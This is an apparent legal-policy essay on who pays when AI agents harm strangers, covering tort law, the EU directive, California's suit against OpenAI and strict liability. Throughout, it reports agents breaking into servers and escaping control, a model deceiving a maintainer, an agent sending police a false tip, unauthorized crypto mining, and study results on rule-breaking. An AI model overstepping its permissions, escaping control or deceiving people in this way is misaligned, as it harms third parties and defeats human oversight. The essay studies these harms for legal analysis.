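In many legal systems, neither negligence nor the property torts may cover a stranger's pure economic loss. Suppose an agent ties up a stranger's server and the stranger loses $100. The stranger can sue for trespass to chattels if the user intended the agent to tie up the server. If the user was only careless and the server is undamaged, the $100 is pure economic loss and may go uncompensated. Agents that work entirely on computers will cause many losses of this kind, because they seldom injure anyone physically and their users seldom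 intend the harm.

### Proposals for adjusting the existing rules

Herbosch thinks that critics exaggerate how badly AI fits existing tort law, since the law has long dealt with complex products and uncertain causes. He relies partly on American product liability, which treats manufacturing and design defects differently. A manufacturing defect, such as a cracked wheel, makes a product differ from its design, and the maker is liable however careful it was. A design defect affects every copy, and the maker is generally liable only if it could reasonably have made the product safer. An agent's bad decisions usually result from its training, which courts would probably treat as part of its design. Herbosch, however, would treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, making the developer liable without proof of carelessness.

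This would make developers pay for more of the harm they are best placed to prevent, but it would be awkward to apply. A court can compare a cracked wheel with a sound one. But every customer of a developer gets the same model, so the court would have to decide what training data would have been adequate, which is much like asking what a reasonable developer would have done. Bad data also may not explain why Alice's agent put a booking ahead of her instructions. Product liability usually excludes pure economic loss too, so her victims might recover nothing even if the data were plainly defective.

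Product liability also requires makers to warn about risks. Herbosch values warnings because they let users take responsibility for informed choices, though he admits that complex systems are hard to explain. A warning protects a stranger only if the user acts on it. Herbosch limits his conclusion to the agents of late 2025 and accepts that rapid progress might require deeper reform. Courts can still apply his framework to the break-ins of 2026, but those break-ins strengthen the case for putting more responsibility on developers.

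Many legal rules depend on what a person intended, but Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that AI agents have no intentions. They would therefore hold an agent's conduct to an objective standard, such as that of a reasonable person, or presume that it intends the foreseeable results of its actions. The people and companies that design and use the agent would be responsible if it fell short. They also argue that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with software.

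Under this approach, the victims would not have to find a mistake in the training of Alice's agent. No reasonable human assistant would break into a company's servers to book a class, so the agent's conduct was clearly substandard. The presumption of intention could also help the victims claim for trespass and conversion, where the lack of human intention is often the main obstacle.

But an objective standard for the agent's conduct does not determine who should pay. Making Alice liable for a break-in she had tried to prevent would come close to strict liability. Comparing her agent with a human assistant may not help the victims either, since an employer can sometimes avoid liability for an employee's crime by showing that the crime had nothing to do with the job. A human standard is also hard to apply when an agent does something no person could, such as comparing a million listings in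 a minute. Critics may object that some agents do have intentions, given how deliberately Mythos 5 deceived a maintainer, but this is less damaging to the proposal because courts applying an objective standard need not settle the question.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce proposes less change in its July 2026 statement. According to Solicitors Journal, the Taskforce looks first to contract and then to negligence, and accepts that both need some adaptation. It also considers vicarious liability difficult to apply to an AI system itself. The statement gives companies and their lawyers some certainty in an area with few decided cases.

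It is not binding, though, and it covers AI in general, not just agents. Solicitors Journal found no court decision directly on agents and asked what reasonable care means for a system whose behaviour its deployer cannot really predict. Even if English law gave Alice's victims a clear answer, its present rule on pure economic loss would probably leave them uncompensated.

### The European Union's new directive

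The EU has gone further by rewriting its Product Liability Directive. Solicitors Journal notes that member states must put the new version into national law by 9 December 2026. It will apply to products put on the market or into service after that date, and it expressly treats software and AI systems as products. Free software counts too, except open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

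The manufacturer of a defective product is liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's ability to learn after its release. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the resulting harm. The maker of a defective component, which could be the model inside an agent, may also be liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, a victim can sue the product's importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract. Alice would owe nothing under the directive, because she only used the product.

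The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

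Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation for their own losses under the directive. It covers death and injury, including medically recognized harm to mental health, as well as damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes data used for professional purposes and property that the owner uses only for work. Pure economic loss or a breach of privacy does not by itself support a claim.

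| Loss caused by a defective agent | Claim under the directive |
|---|---|
| Publishing a patient's medical file causes the patient a diagnosed depressive illness | Yes, for harm to mental health |
| The agent erases the only copies of a family's photographs | Yes, for destroying personal data files |
| The agent erases a wedding photographer's business files | No, because the photographer uses them professionally |
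| Private files become public but remain intact | No, because a leak neither destroys nor corrupts them |
| Identity thieves take $3,000 using leaked card details | No, because the loss is purely economic |
| Downtime costs a cloud company $40,000 | No, because a company cannot claim |

The directive would not cover any of the $70,000 in Alice's case. Her victims would have to use national tort law or European data-protection law, which lets people claim for financial and emotional harm from organisations that unlawfully mishandle their data. The directive's presumptions would also not help a company suing in negligence. Herbosch notes that the EU considered, but never adopted, a presumption of causality for victims of AI who had proved fault.

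Manufacturers also have a defence, which member states may remove, if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could matter for behaviour that no developer has seen before, but it should be much harder to use for break-ins by agents now that several developers have reported them.

The directive was designed mainly for products that injure people or damage their belongings. It may work well for an agent that controls a heating system or a delivery robot, but it does much less for strangers affected by one that books, buys and searches online.

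### California's suit against OpenAI

The largest case so far over harm to outsiders alleges a public nuisance and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law, rather than negligence or product liability. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion and similar incidents. Florida's June suit over harm to ChatGPT's users does allege negligence and breaches of product liability law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

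California alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to the state's investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that other targets included the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, and that some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

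A public nuisance is an interference with a right that a community or many people share, such as the right to use a road. The state doesn't have to prove each person's financial loss, so it can avoid much of the difficulty that Alice's victims would face. The state also argues in its complaint that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments, a cost that negligence law rarely covers. If 100,000 organisations each spend $500 on extra defences, they lose $50 million in total even if no agent ever attacks them.

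Courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance extends beyond land and roads. In California, a public nuisance claim succeeded against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, and they agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. Oklahoma's supreme court took a narrower view in 2021 and threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioids. California's record favours the state, but OpenAI can argue that break-ins at particular companies do not interfere with a right shared by the whole public.

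The unfair competition claim rests partly on Bonta's argument that OpenAI's promises about safety and security misled the public, as reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). This claim may be easier to prove than nuisance, because the state can compare what OpenAI said about its testing with what it did. But a company could avoid such claims by making fewer promises, which would not make its agents any safer for outsiders.

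The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations and abate the nuisance. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of profits from the violations, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalties would total at most $400,000. Counting misleading statements separately could produce far more. In an earlier case over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic implants, California courts counted more than 240,000 violations and imposed about $302 million in penalties.

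The victims might receive little of this money. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes the restitution claim as an attempt to restore what individuals and organisations lost. But California's supreme court held in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003) that restitution under the Unfair Competition Law returns money or property in which the claimant had an ownership interest. Hugging Face paid forensic specialists for the clean-up and did not pay that money to OpenAI, so restitution probably would not cover it. An order to improve containment could prevent future harm, but it would not compensate past victims. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public interest law nonprofit has separately sued to hold OpenAI liable for the attack.

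OpenAI replied that the state appeared to be singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Those steps may persuade a judge that a broad order is unnecessary, though they came after the attack.

The point about other labs could help OpenAI show that even careful developers cannot yet prevent such incidents. It would not be a complete defence to a negligence claim, because a whole industry can be careless. Learned Hand held this in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugboats lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm. He rejected the tug owner's defence that few tugs carried radios to receive weather warnings. If every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI would also find it harder to argue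 that the attack was unforeseeable.

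## Why the user's gain can exceed what the law charges

California can sue OpenAI without proving what any one victim lost, but most people harmed by an agent will have to bring their own claims. If those claims often fail, harming strangers can stay profitable. The argument runs as follows:

1. A principal tends to let an agent harm outsiders when the principal's gain is larger than the expected legal cost.
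2. The expected legal cost equals the harm only if somebody traces the act to the principal, the victim sues successfully, the law compensates the whole loss, and the principal can pay.
3. AI agents make these conditions less likely to hold.
4. Some acts that do more harm than good therefore stay profitable for the people whose agents carry them out.

The conclusion depends only partly on premise 3. If the conditions sometimes fail for people who act without software, some harmful acts are already profitable, and agents would only make them more common.

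### Calculating the expected legal cost

A simple formula combines the conditions in premise 2:

Expected legal cost = (chance traced) × (chance sued successfully) × (the smaller of recoverable loss and assets)

In the running example, the faster route earns the user $60 and costs a stranger $100. Suppose the stranger has a 50% chance of tracing the agent to the user and, if they do, a 40% chance of suing successfully. The law compensates $70 of the loss, which the user can afford to pay. The expected legal cost is 0.5 × 0.4 × $70 = $14, so the user has an expected net gain of $46, even though the two people together lose $40.

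These probabilities are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI agents. The table changes one condition at a time, then combines them.

| What goes wrong | Expected legal cost | Does a user who gains $60 take the faster route? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 | No |
| The law compensates only $70 | $70 | No |
| The stranger traces the agent half the time | $50 | Yes |
| The stranger sues successfully 40% of the time | $40 | Yes |
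| All three | $14 | Yes |
| All three, and the user has only $25 | $5 | Yes |

Several mild weaknesses can have the same effect as one severe one. If both chances were 80% and the law compensated 80% of the loss, the expected legal cost would be about $51, still too low to stop the user.

The formula leaves out fines, lost reputation and the defendant's own legal fees, which can exceed a small claim. It also applies to a deployer or developer deciding whether to pay for a safeguard, though their chances of being traced and sued will differ from the user's.

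### Agents that nobody can trace

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 that lets its AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and send cheaper AI agents to examine the router and nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents visit the house, which has been using other people's networks without permission, including a defence contractor's. The cheaper AI agents no longer exist. An agent that identified itself as a version of the assistant had authorized the connection, but nobody admits to running it, and the remaining suppliers deny that their software did anything wrong.

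In this story, the FBI finds the house without much trouble, but nobody can work out which company's software produced the decision to use the networks. If a victim has to prove which of several suppliers was at fault and cannot, none of them pays, even if one could have prevented the harm cheaply. That leaves the household as the obvious defendant, although it knew less than anyone about what was happening.

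Finding the principal is harder when an agent runs on a rented server under a false name. Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents casually wreaking economic havoc*, notes that the person responsible may have started the agent months earlier. Tracing every action back to that person, even when possible, is unlikely to be cheap or easy. Hadfield expects victims to enforce rules less often when enforcement is expensive, which makes those rules weaker deterrents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly treats a record linking an agent's decisions to its actions as necessary for any liability rule to work. Registration could help supply that link.

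### Losses that are not worth suing over

A victim who has found the user may still not sue if suing would cost more than it would recover. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) gives an example in which a $100 harm is certain unless the injurer spends $1 on care, which reduces the chance of harm to 1%. Suing would cost the victim $200, so the victim wouldn't sue. The injurer therefore doesn't spend the $1, and the harm always occurs.

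If the injurer knew that the victim would sue anyway, it would be worth spending the $1 on care. The average total cost would then fall from $100 to $4, made up of the $1 and a 1% chance of $300 in harm and legal costs. But a victim decides whether to sue after the harm has happened. The lawsuit would mainly make other injurers more careful, and the victim gets nothing for that.

Small-claims courts reduce the problem, as Jake Moffatt's case against Air Canada showed. But Moffatt knew whom to sue and had a copy of the chatbot's answer. Small-claims courts help much less when thousands of people each lose a little. If 100,000 Hugging Face users each spent $2 worth of time replacing their access tokens, they lost $200,000 in total, but none would sue over $2.

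A class action lets many victims sue together. It works best when a single wealthy defendant has harmed all of them in the same way. It does little to help a website that loses five cents to each of 2,000 unconnected users, because the site would have to investigate 2,000 agents to collect $100.

### Losses that the law leaves out

Courts often refuse to compensate pure economic loss in negligence cases, and they may leave out other losses because they are hard to measure. Suppose an agent knocks a new online shop offline for a weekend. The owner pays $300 for repairs and probably loses about $700 in profit, but has no earlier sales figures to prove it. If a court considers the lost profit too speculative, the owner can recover only $300.

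Shavell suggests that rough estimates may be better than leaving such losses out. An estimate of the shop's lost profit might be $500 or $900, but if estimates are too high as often as they are too low, injurers will pay about the right amount on average. Counting the lost profit as zero makes them pay too little every time. Courts might reasonably ignore a loss if estimating it would cost more than the better incentives are worth, but an AI system that can compare the shop with thousands of similar ones should make estimates cheaper.

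Fault is also hard to prove, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt and, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes, the user often cannot foresee them.

Users have a reason to give agents vague instructions. Telling an agent to break into a competitor's server creates evidence of intent, while a user who asked only for the lowest possible price can say afterwards that the break-in was a surprise. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a victim would have to show that the user suspected what the agent might do and chose not to find out.

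### Harm that remains after reasonable care

Careful users owe nothing in negligence for the harm their agents still cause, so they have no legal reason to run their agents less often. Shavell describes this as a failure to control people's level of activity, meaning how often they do something rather than how carefully.

Suppose a user can send out a purchasing agent up to five times a day, and the successive runs are worth $12, $9, $6, $4 and $1 to the user. Reasonable care costs $2 a run and still leaves an average of $5 in harm to strangers. The full cost of each run is therefore $7, and only the first two are worth more than that. But the user pays only the $2, so the agent makes four runs. The third and fourth are worth $10 to the user but cost $14 in total, including the harm to strangers.

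A court could in theory find that running the agent four times was itself careless. Shavell explains that courts rarely reason this way because they would need to know how often the defendant did the activity and what each repetition was worth. Courts have the same difficulty with anything else they cannot easily observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror or, perhaps, how closely a user reads an agent's progress reports.

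Agents make this gap more important because each extra run costs so little. A person who had to pay an assistant to call every hotel in town would probably stop after a few calls. That expense, rather than the law, spared the hotels' staff hundreds of pointless calls.

### Defendants who cannot pay

A judgment-proof defendant cannot pay the full damages a court would award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability like one of $30,000, because they cannot lose more than they have. They may take too little care, or do something they would avoid if they had to pay for all its consequences.

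The problem is worst for rare, large losses. Take a user with $20,000 whose agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 million loss. The expected harm is $100, so a precaution that removed the risk would be worth up to $100. But the user can pay no more than $20,000, so their expected payment is at most $2, even if somebody always traces the agent and sues successfully. If the chance of tracing the agent were 50% and the chance of a successful suit were 40%, as in the running example, the expected payment would fall to 40 cents.

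Limited assets are less likely to keep a firm from taking precautions under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a firm has $60,000 in assets, and its agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $100,000 loss. Monitoring costs $700 a year and reduces the chance to 1%, which prevents $1,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, monitoring would reduce the firm's expected payment by only $600, because the firm can pay at most $60,000, so it won't monitor. Under negligence, a firm that monitors properly owes nothing. Monitoring therefore saves it an expected payment of $1,200, which is more than the $700 it spends. A firm with less than $35,000 would skip the monitoring under either rule.

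Large developers can pay for most of the harms described so far, so the problem matters most when the law makes only a user or a small deployer liable. But even a wealthy company can cause more harm than it can pay for. Shavell's example is a power company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021) applies the same reasoning to AI that develops in ways its designers never intended.

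Defendants whom nobody can find and defendants who cannot pay both make the expected legal cost too low. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate them because they affect incentives differently. If victims trace a wealthy user only half the time, doubling the damages would bring the expected cost back up to the harm. Higher damages do not change the incentives of a user who has already lost everything.

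### Copying, speed and competition

Once an agent has found a profitable but harmful method, other users can copy it at almost no cost. If 1,000 unconnected users each take the faster route once, they gain $60,000 in total and cause $100,000 of harm, but each still has an expected legal cost of only $14. One user who ran 1,000 copies would face more legal risk, because a pattern of similar attacks is easier to notice and $100,000 is worth suing over.

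An agent's speed lets a mistake grow before anyone can stop it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that places forty orders before anyone looks, whereas a clerk's error would probably have stopped at one. If each order costs the supplier $500, the loss grows from $500 to $20,000. A user with $8,000 could pay for only sixteen of the orders. Speed can therefore make a user judgment-proof, or unable to pay the full damages, even if they could easily have paid for an ordinary mistake.

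Competition pressures users who would prefer not to harm third parties. Suppose ten resellers use agents to find stock, and nine let their agents take the faster route. Each of the nine comes out $46 ahead per job after allowing for legal costs and can cut prices by almost that much. The tenth has to copy them or lose customers. Buyers eventually get most of the saving, while third parties still bear the harm.

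Shavell finds a similar result for competing firms under negligence law. Their prices cover production and reasonable care, but not the harm that still occurs despite that care, so people buy more of the product than they would if the price included that harm. Strangers, unlike customers, cannot put pressure on the seller by refusing to buy.

### Which premises have evidence

The second premise is largely arithmetic, since lowering any number in the formula lowers the expected legal cost. Shavell's conclusions about activity levels and limited assets come from mathematical models in which people weigh their own costs and benefits. His reasoning is sound if people behave roughly that way, but nobody seems to have tested it on people who use AI agents.

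The cheating experiments by Köbis and colleagues give the first premise some support, but the participants faced no legal penalty, so we cannot tell from the results how large a penalty would have stopped them.

There is better evidence that agents will take a harmful route nobody asked for. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models in simulated business roles, such as managing investments, setting wages and pricing services. Each model had to pursue a target while obeying rules against practices such as hiding fees or paying less than the minimum wage. The models broke the rules in 8.5% to 40.6% of their actions. The range was still 10.1% to 29.5% when neither the user nor anyone else in the simulation encouraged a violation.

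In one test, agents managing investments had to keep risky holdings below a limit. All eight models refused every time the user explicitly asked them to exceed it. When the user gave them only a target for returns, two models exceeded the limit in more than 90% of their actions and two others in more than 30%. With the two worst models, a user who gave this vaguer instruction would usually have got the forbidden result without having an incriminating request to explain. Across the whole study, however, six of the eight models broke the rules more often when users asked them to.

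Ling and colleagues also ran the agents for 30 rounds while gradually raising the targets. Some agents that obeyed the rules at first later began to break them. This makes competitive pressure more worrying, because a business that is losing customers will probably set its agent harder targets. The models were older than the best ones available in late 2026, and the simulations involved no real money or victims.

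The incidents of 2026 partly support the third premise, since neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia seems to have traced the intruder without OpenAI's help. But a skilled human hacker can also stay hidden for months, and nobody has compared how often victims trace agents with how often they trace people or ordinary software. The claims about copying and competition are still mostly theoretical.

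### People and companies already use these gaps

Shavell's work doesn't depend on AI. *Death of Liability* compares the liability system to a poker game in which the chips are the players' wealth. Players can lose only the chips they put in the pot, but those who hold their chips back can still play and win almost as much. Companies can similarly limit what they can lose by giving risky work to a subsidiary or contractor with few assets. A critic could fairly conclude that the problem is weak liability law, and that agents are only the latest way to exploit it.

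Replacing employees with software removes a safeguard, because an employee can refuse to harm a stranger, report the boss or testify later. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that, in a die-roll task run by Köbis and colleagues, people acting as agents obeyed 42% of fully dishonest instructions, while the older AI models tested obeyed 93%. In a version about reporting income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%.

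O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, warn that agents will become increasingly able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. An essay in Lawfare calls agents "AI henchmen" if they are trained to be loyal to their principals but not to obey the law. The essay is mainly about government, but a company that used such agents would also have fewer employees who might object.

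### Reputation and bans

Users and companies can face losses besides those from a lawsuit. Suppose the user in the running example has a shopping account worth $100 and a 50% chance of losing it for taking the faster route. This expected loss of $50 raises the total expected cost from $14 to $64, which is enough to deter a user who gains $60. A platform can close the account without going to court or learning the user's real name.

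Bans work when the victim controls something the user wants. Amazon can close an account, but a volunteer who wastes an hour on a false bug report or a person whose medical file has leaked may have nothing to withhold. A banned user may be able to open another account, and a platform may ban agents that threaten its profits while ignoring those that harm other people.

Evidence on reputation comes from studies of companies that broke environmental laws, because their victims were also often third parties. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that these companies' market value fell by about as much as their legal penalties. If customers and business partners had also punished them, the fall should have been larger. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer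 data and again found no significant reputational loss on average.

A likely explanation is that a polluted river does not make a company's products any worse for its customers. Similarly, an agent that gets its user a cheaper hotel by overloading a stranger's server may be no worse for that user. AI developers are more likely than most polluters to lose customers over the harm they cause, because businesses thinking of buying an agent may be frightened if it breaks into other people's systems. But this fear protects strangers only when customers hear about the harm and think it could happen to them.

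### Better records

Agents may be easier to hold responsible than people because they can log everything they do, and few employees could produce a comparable record. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes using these logs as the main evidence in court. A complete log would contain the time of each user instruction, the agent's replies and intermediate reasoning, its use of other software and any changes to the system.

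Good logs would make a case easier to win, but they help less with finding the defendant, because a stranger does not know whose logs to ask for. If logs doubled the chance of a successful suit in the running example from 40% to 80%, the expected legal cost would rise from $14 to $28. Even if every suit succeeded, the expected cost would be only $35, because the stranger would still trace the agent half the time and recover $70 per successful suit.

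The person who holds an agent's log may have the most to lose from it. A company that keeps complete records could face more successful claims than one that deletes them every night, unless the law penalizes the deletion. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can decide whether to keep a log at all.

### When charging the full harm deters too much

Charging users for all the harm can also stop worthwhile acts that benefit outsiders, such as taking a faster route that happens to reveal a software flaw. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* raises the related concern that heavy liability could discourage operators, software engineers and data suppliers from developing useful technology. On this view, the gaps in the law act as a rough subsidy.

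Gaps in enforcement are a poor subsidy because they reward the wrong people. Suppose two users each have an agent that would earn them $60 and cause $100 of harm. The first user acts openly, and her agent would also reveal a flaw whose repair is worth $50 to other people. She has a 90% chance of being traced and, if traced, a 90% chance of having to pay the full loss. Her expected legal cost is $81, so she decides not to go ahead. The second user hides his identity, and his agent helps nobody else. His expected legal cost is $14, so he goes ahead. The law has deterred an act with a net benefit of $10 and allowed one with a net loss of $40.

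Most of the benefits of consumer agents go to their users. If an agent saves a traveller three hours, the developer can charge the traveller for that benefit. A subsidy makes more sense for research that other developers can use freely, and governments can fund that separately.

A stronger argument against trying to collect every loss through the courts is the expense. Shavell reports estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar that victims receive. Courts also sometimes misjudge who was careless, which can lead people to take more care than the risk justifies. For a $100 loss, a spending limit or a technical barrier may be cheaper than making somebody pay afterwards.

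## Stricter liability and higher damages

The Trump administration would rather make AI companies pay for harm than write new safety rules for them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the creators of AI should be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He also ruled out giving the labs a "liability shield" and held OpenAI's management responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). A week earlier, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*).

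The administration mostly has existing law in mind, but that law may not make anyone pay. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts are doubtful because few precedents establish who owes damages for a rogue agent or how careful its developer must be. The main hacking statute also requires intent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted by Stanciuc).

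On 9 October a White House task force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Anthropic had just revealed that one of its internal agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The task force threatened unspecified consequences for companies that failed to act, but this threat does not give injured third parties a legal claim.

If lawsuits are to take the place of safety rules, the law probably has to change. Two proposals in Congress would change it. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make operators and developers liable for hacking by agents. A developer would be liable only if it had failed to put reasonable limits on its model's hacking abilities, so victims would still have to prove carelessness.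 Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further and hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue.

### Liability without fault

Strict liability has long applied to dangerous things. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger, whose owner must in many places compensate anyone it hurts, whatever precautions the owner took. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable even though he had not been careless himself. Some members of IMDA's working group thought an agent's unexpected behaviour resembled the escaping water, but others did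 not want to class agents as dangerous things.

The most practical argument for strict liability is that victims would not have to prove what went wrong. The people whose files leaked when Alice's assistant broke into a cloud company would not need to find a mistake in the model's training. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) as a model bill for state legislatures. The bill would impose strict liability on the developers of the most powerful models. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few labs have access to the evidence. But the bill covers only catastrophic harm, so Alice's victims would get nothing under it.

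Under strict liability, users would also pay for the harm that remains after they take reasonable care. In the earlier example, a careful user who had to pay for the $5 of harm from each run would run the purchasing agent twice a day instead of four times.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) adds a fairness argument from the legal scholar George Fletcher. Two drivers on the same road put each other at similar risk, so it is reasonable for each to pay only when at fault. But someone who stores files with a cloud company poses no comparable risk to Alice or to the firm that sold her the agent. Fletcher argues that people who impose such one-sided risks should pay for the resulting harm even when they are not at fault.

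American courts could not easily reach this result on their own. They usually reserve strict liability for uncommon activities that threaten serious physical harm even when people are careful. Consumer agents are already common, and the harm they cause is mostly financial. A statute could remove the fault requirement, but it would also have to cover pure economic loss, or Alice's victims would still go unpaid. It also would not help a stranger find the user whose agent harmed them.

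A less drastic reform would extend vicarious liability to AI agents, making a company liable for its agent's conduct whenever the same conduct by an employee would have been a wrong. The company would be liable if its agent committed a break-in, but not if it bought the last concert ticket. The law would have to drop its requirement that a person commit the wrong. This rule would suit businesses better than consumers like Alice, who cannot supervise an agent all night or absorb a large loss.

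### The objections

Members of IMDA's group worried that strict liability would expose companies to open-ended damages. Harm from an agent can spread widely and unpredictably, unlike water from a burst reservoir, which floods the land around it. Firms that cannot estimate their losses may stay out of some markets. Kahn warns that strict liability could also curtail open-source AI, because a developer that gives a model away has no revenue to pay damages with. He adds that it could push AI companies into their customers' businesses, since a company that must pay for its customers' mistakes might prefer to run the travel agency or brokerage itself.

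Users might also become careless if somebody else always paid. The group's remaining worry was that strict liability would treat a firm that invested in testing exactly like one that did not. But a firm that tests should cause fewer accidents and so pay less. In the earlier example, a seller's agents commit five break-ins a year, each costing outsiders $70,000. Testing costs $200,000 and prevents three of them. The table shows what the seller pays in total.

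| | Seller tests | Seller does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, every claim succeeds | $340,000 | $350,000 |
| Strict liability, 80% of claims succeed | $312,000 | $280,000 |
| Negligence, every claim succeeds | $200,000 | $350,000 |
| Negligence, 80% of claims against a careless seller succeed | $200,000 | $280,000 |

If every claim succeeds, a seller under strict liability saves $10,000 by testing, the same amount that testing saves society. But if a fifth of the claims fail, the seller does better by skipping the tests. Under negligence, the seller still tests because testing frees it from all liability. The objection therefore has some merit when many victims never collect.

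The table overstates how well negligence works, though, because victims who must prove fault will win less often. If fewer than about 57% of them won, the seller would skip the tests under negligence too. The testing is also barely worth its cost. If it cost $50,000, strict liability would encourage it as long as at least 24% of claims succeeded. Some members of the group replied instead that companies knowingly release unpredictable agents, so being careful should not excuse a company.

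The group discussed several ways to limit strict liability:

- **High-risk uses only.** This would make exposure easier to predict, but lawmakers would have to guess where the danger lies. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal while researching public spending on medicine, which few people would have listed as a high-risk use.
- **A cap on damages.** A firm that can never owe more than $1 million has no legal reason to prevent the part of a loss above $1 million. The cap would make a rich company behave like a judgment-proof one.
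- **A limit on distance.** A company might pay only for harm one or two steps removed from the agent. The cloud company would be one step from Alice's agent, and the victims of identity theft perhaps two or three.
- **Agents sold to consumers only.** This would cover Alice's assistant but neither of OpenAI's internal agents.

A cap seems the most defensible of these if it is high enough to limit damages only in disasters. The others would exclude third parties because of facts about the agent that don't affect their loss.

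### User, deployer or developer

Even when victims don't have to prove fault, the law must settle whom they can sue. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customized the agent and the user who gave it the task as possible defendants. IMDA's group considered letting victims claim from any company in a defined group, whose members would then divide the damages according to how much control each had. Since the division could take years, the law might name one company to pay first. Either arrangement would help victims, who would need to find only one of the companies.

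*Acting with AI* proposes dividing the loss according to how the user and the agent interacted. A court would read the agent's log and ask whether the user set a goal, whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harmful act, and whether the act was within the agent's permissions. It would also ask whether the agent took a risky action, such as one that affects a third party, without first getting confirmation.

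Alice's agent broke into the servers to get the card details it needed to reach the goal she had set, so the break-in was an unauthorized means to an authorized end. *Acting with AI* compares this to hiring an independent contractor, where the client chooses the result but not the method and usually does not pay for the contractor's wrongs. The companies that gave the agent such power without an effective check would pay instead. Alibaba's ROME, by contrast, mined cryptocurrency, which had nothing to do with its assigned tasks. The paper likens such conduct to an employee's "frolic", a departure from the job so complete that the employer is not responsible for it. The developer would then be strictly liable for a defective design.

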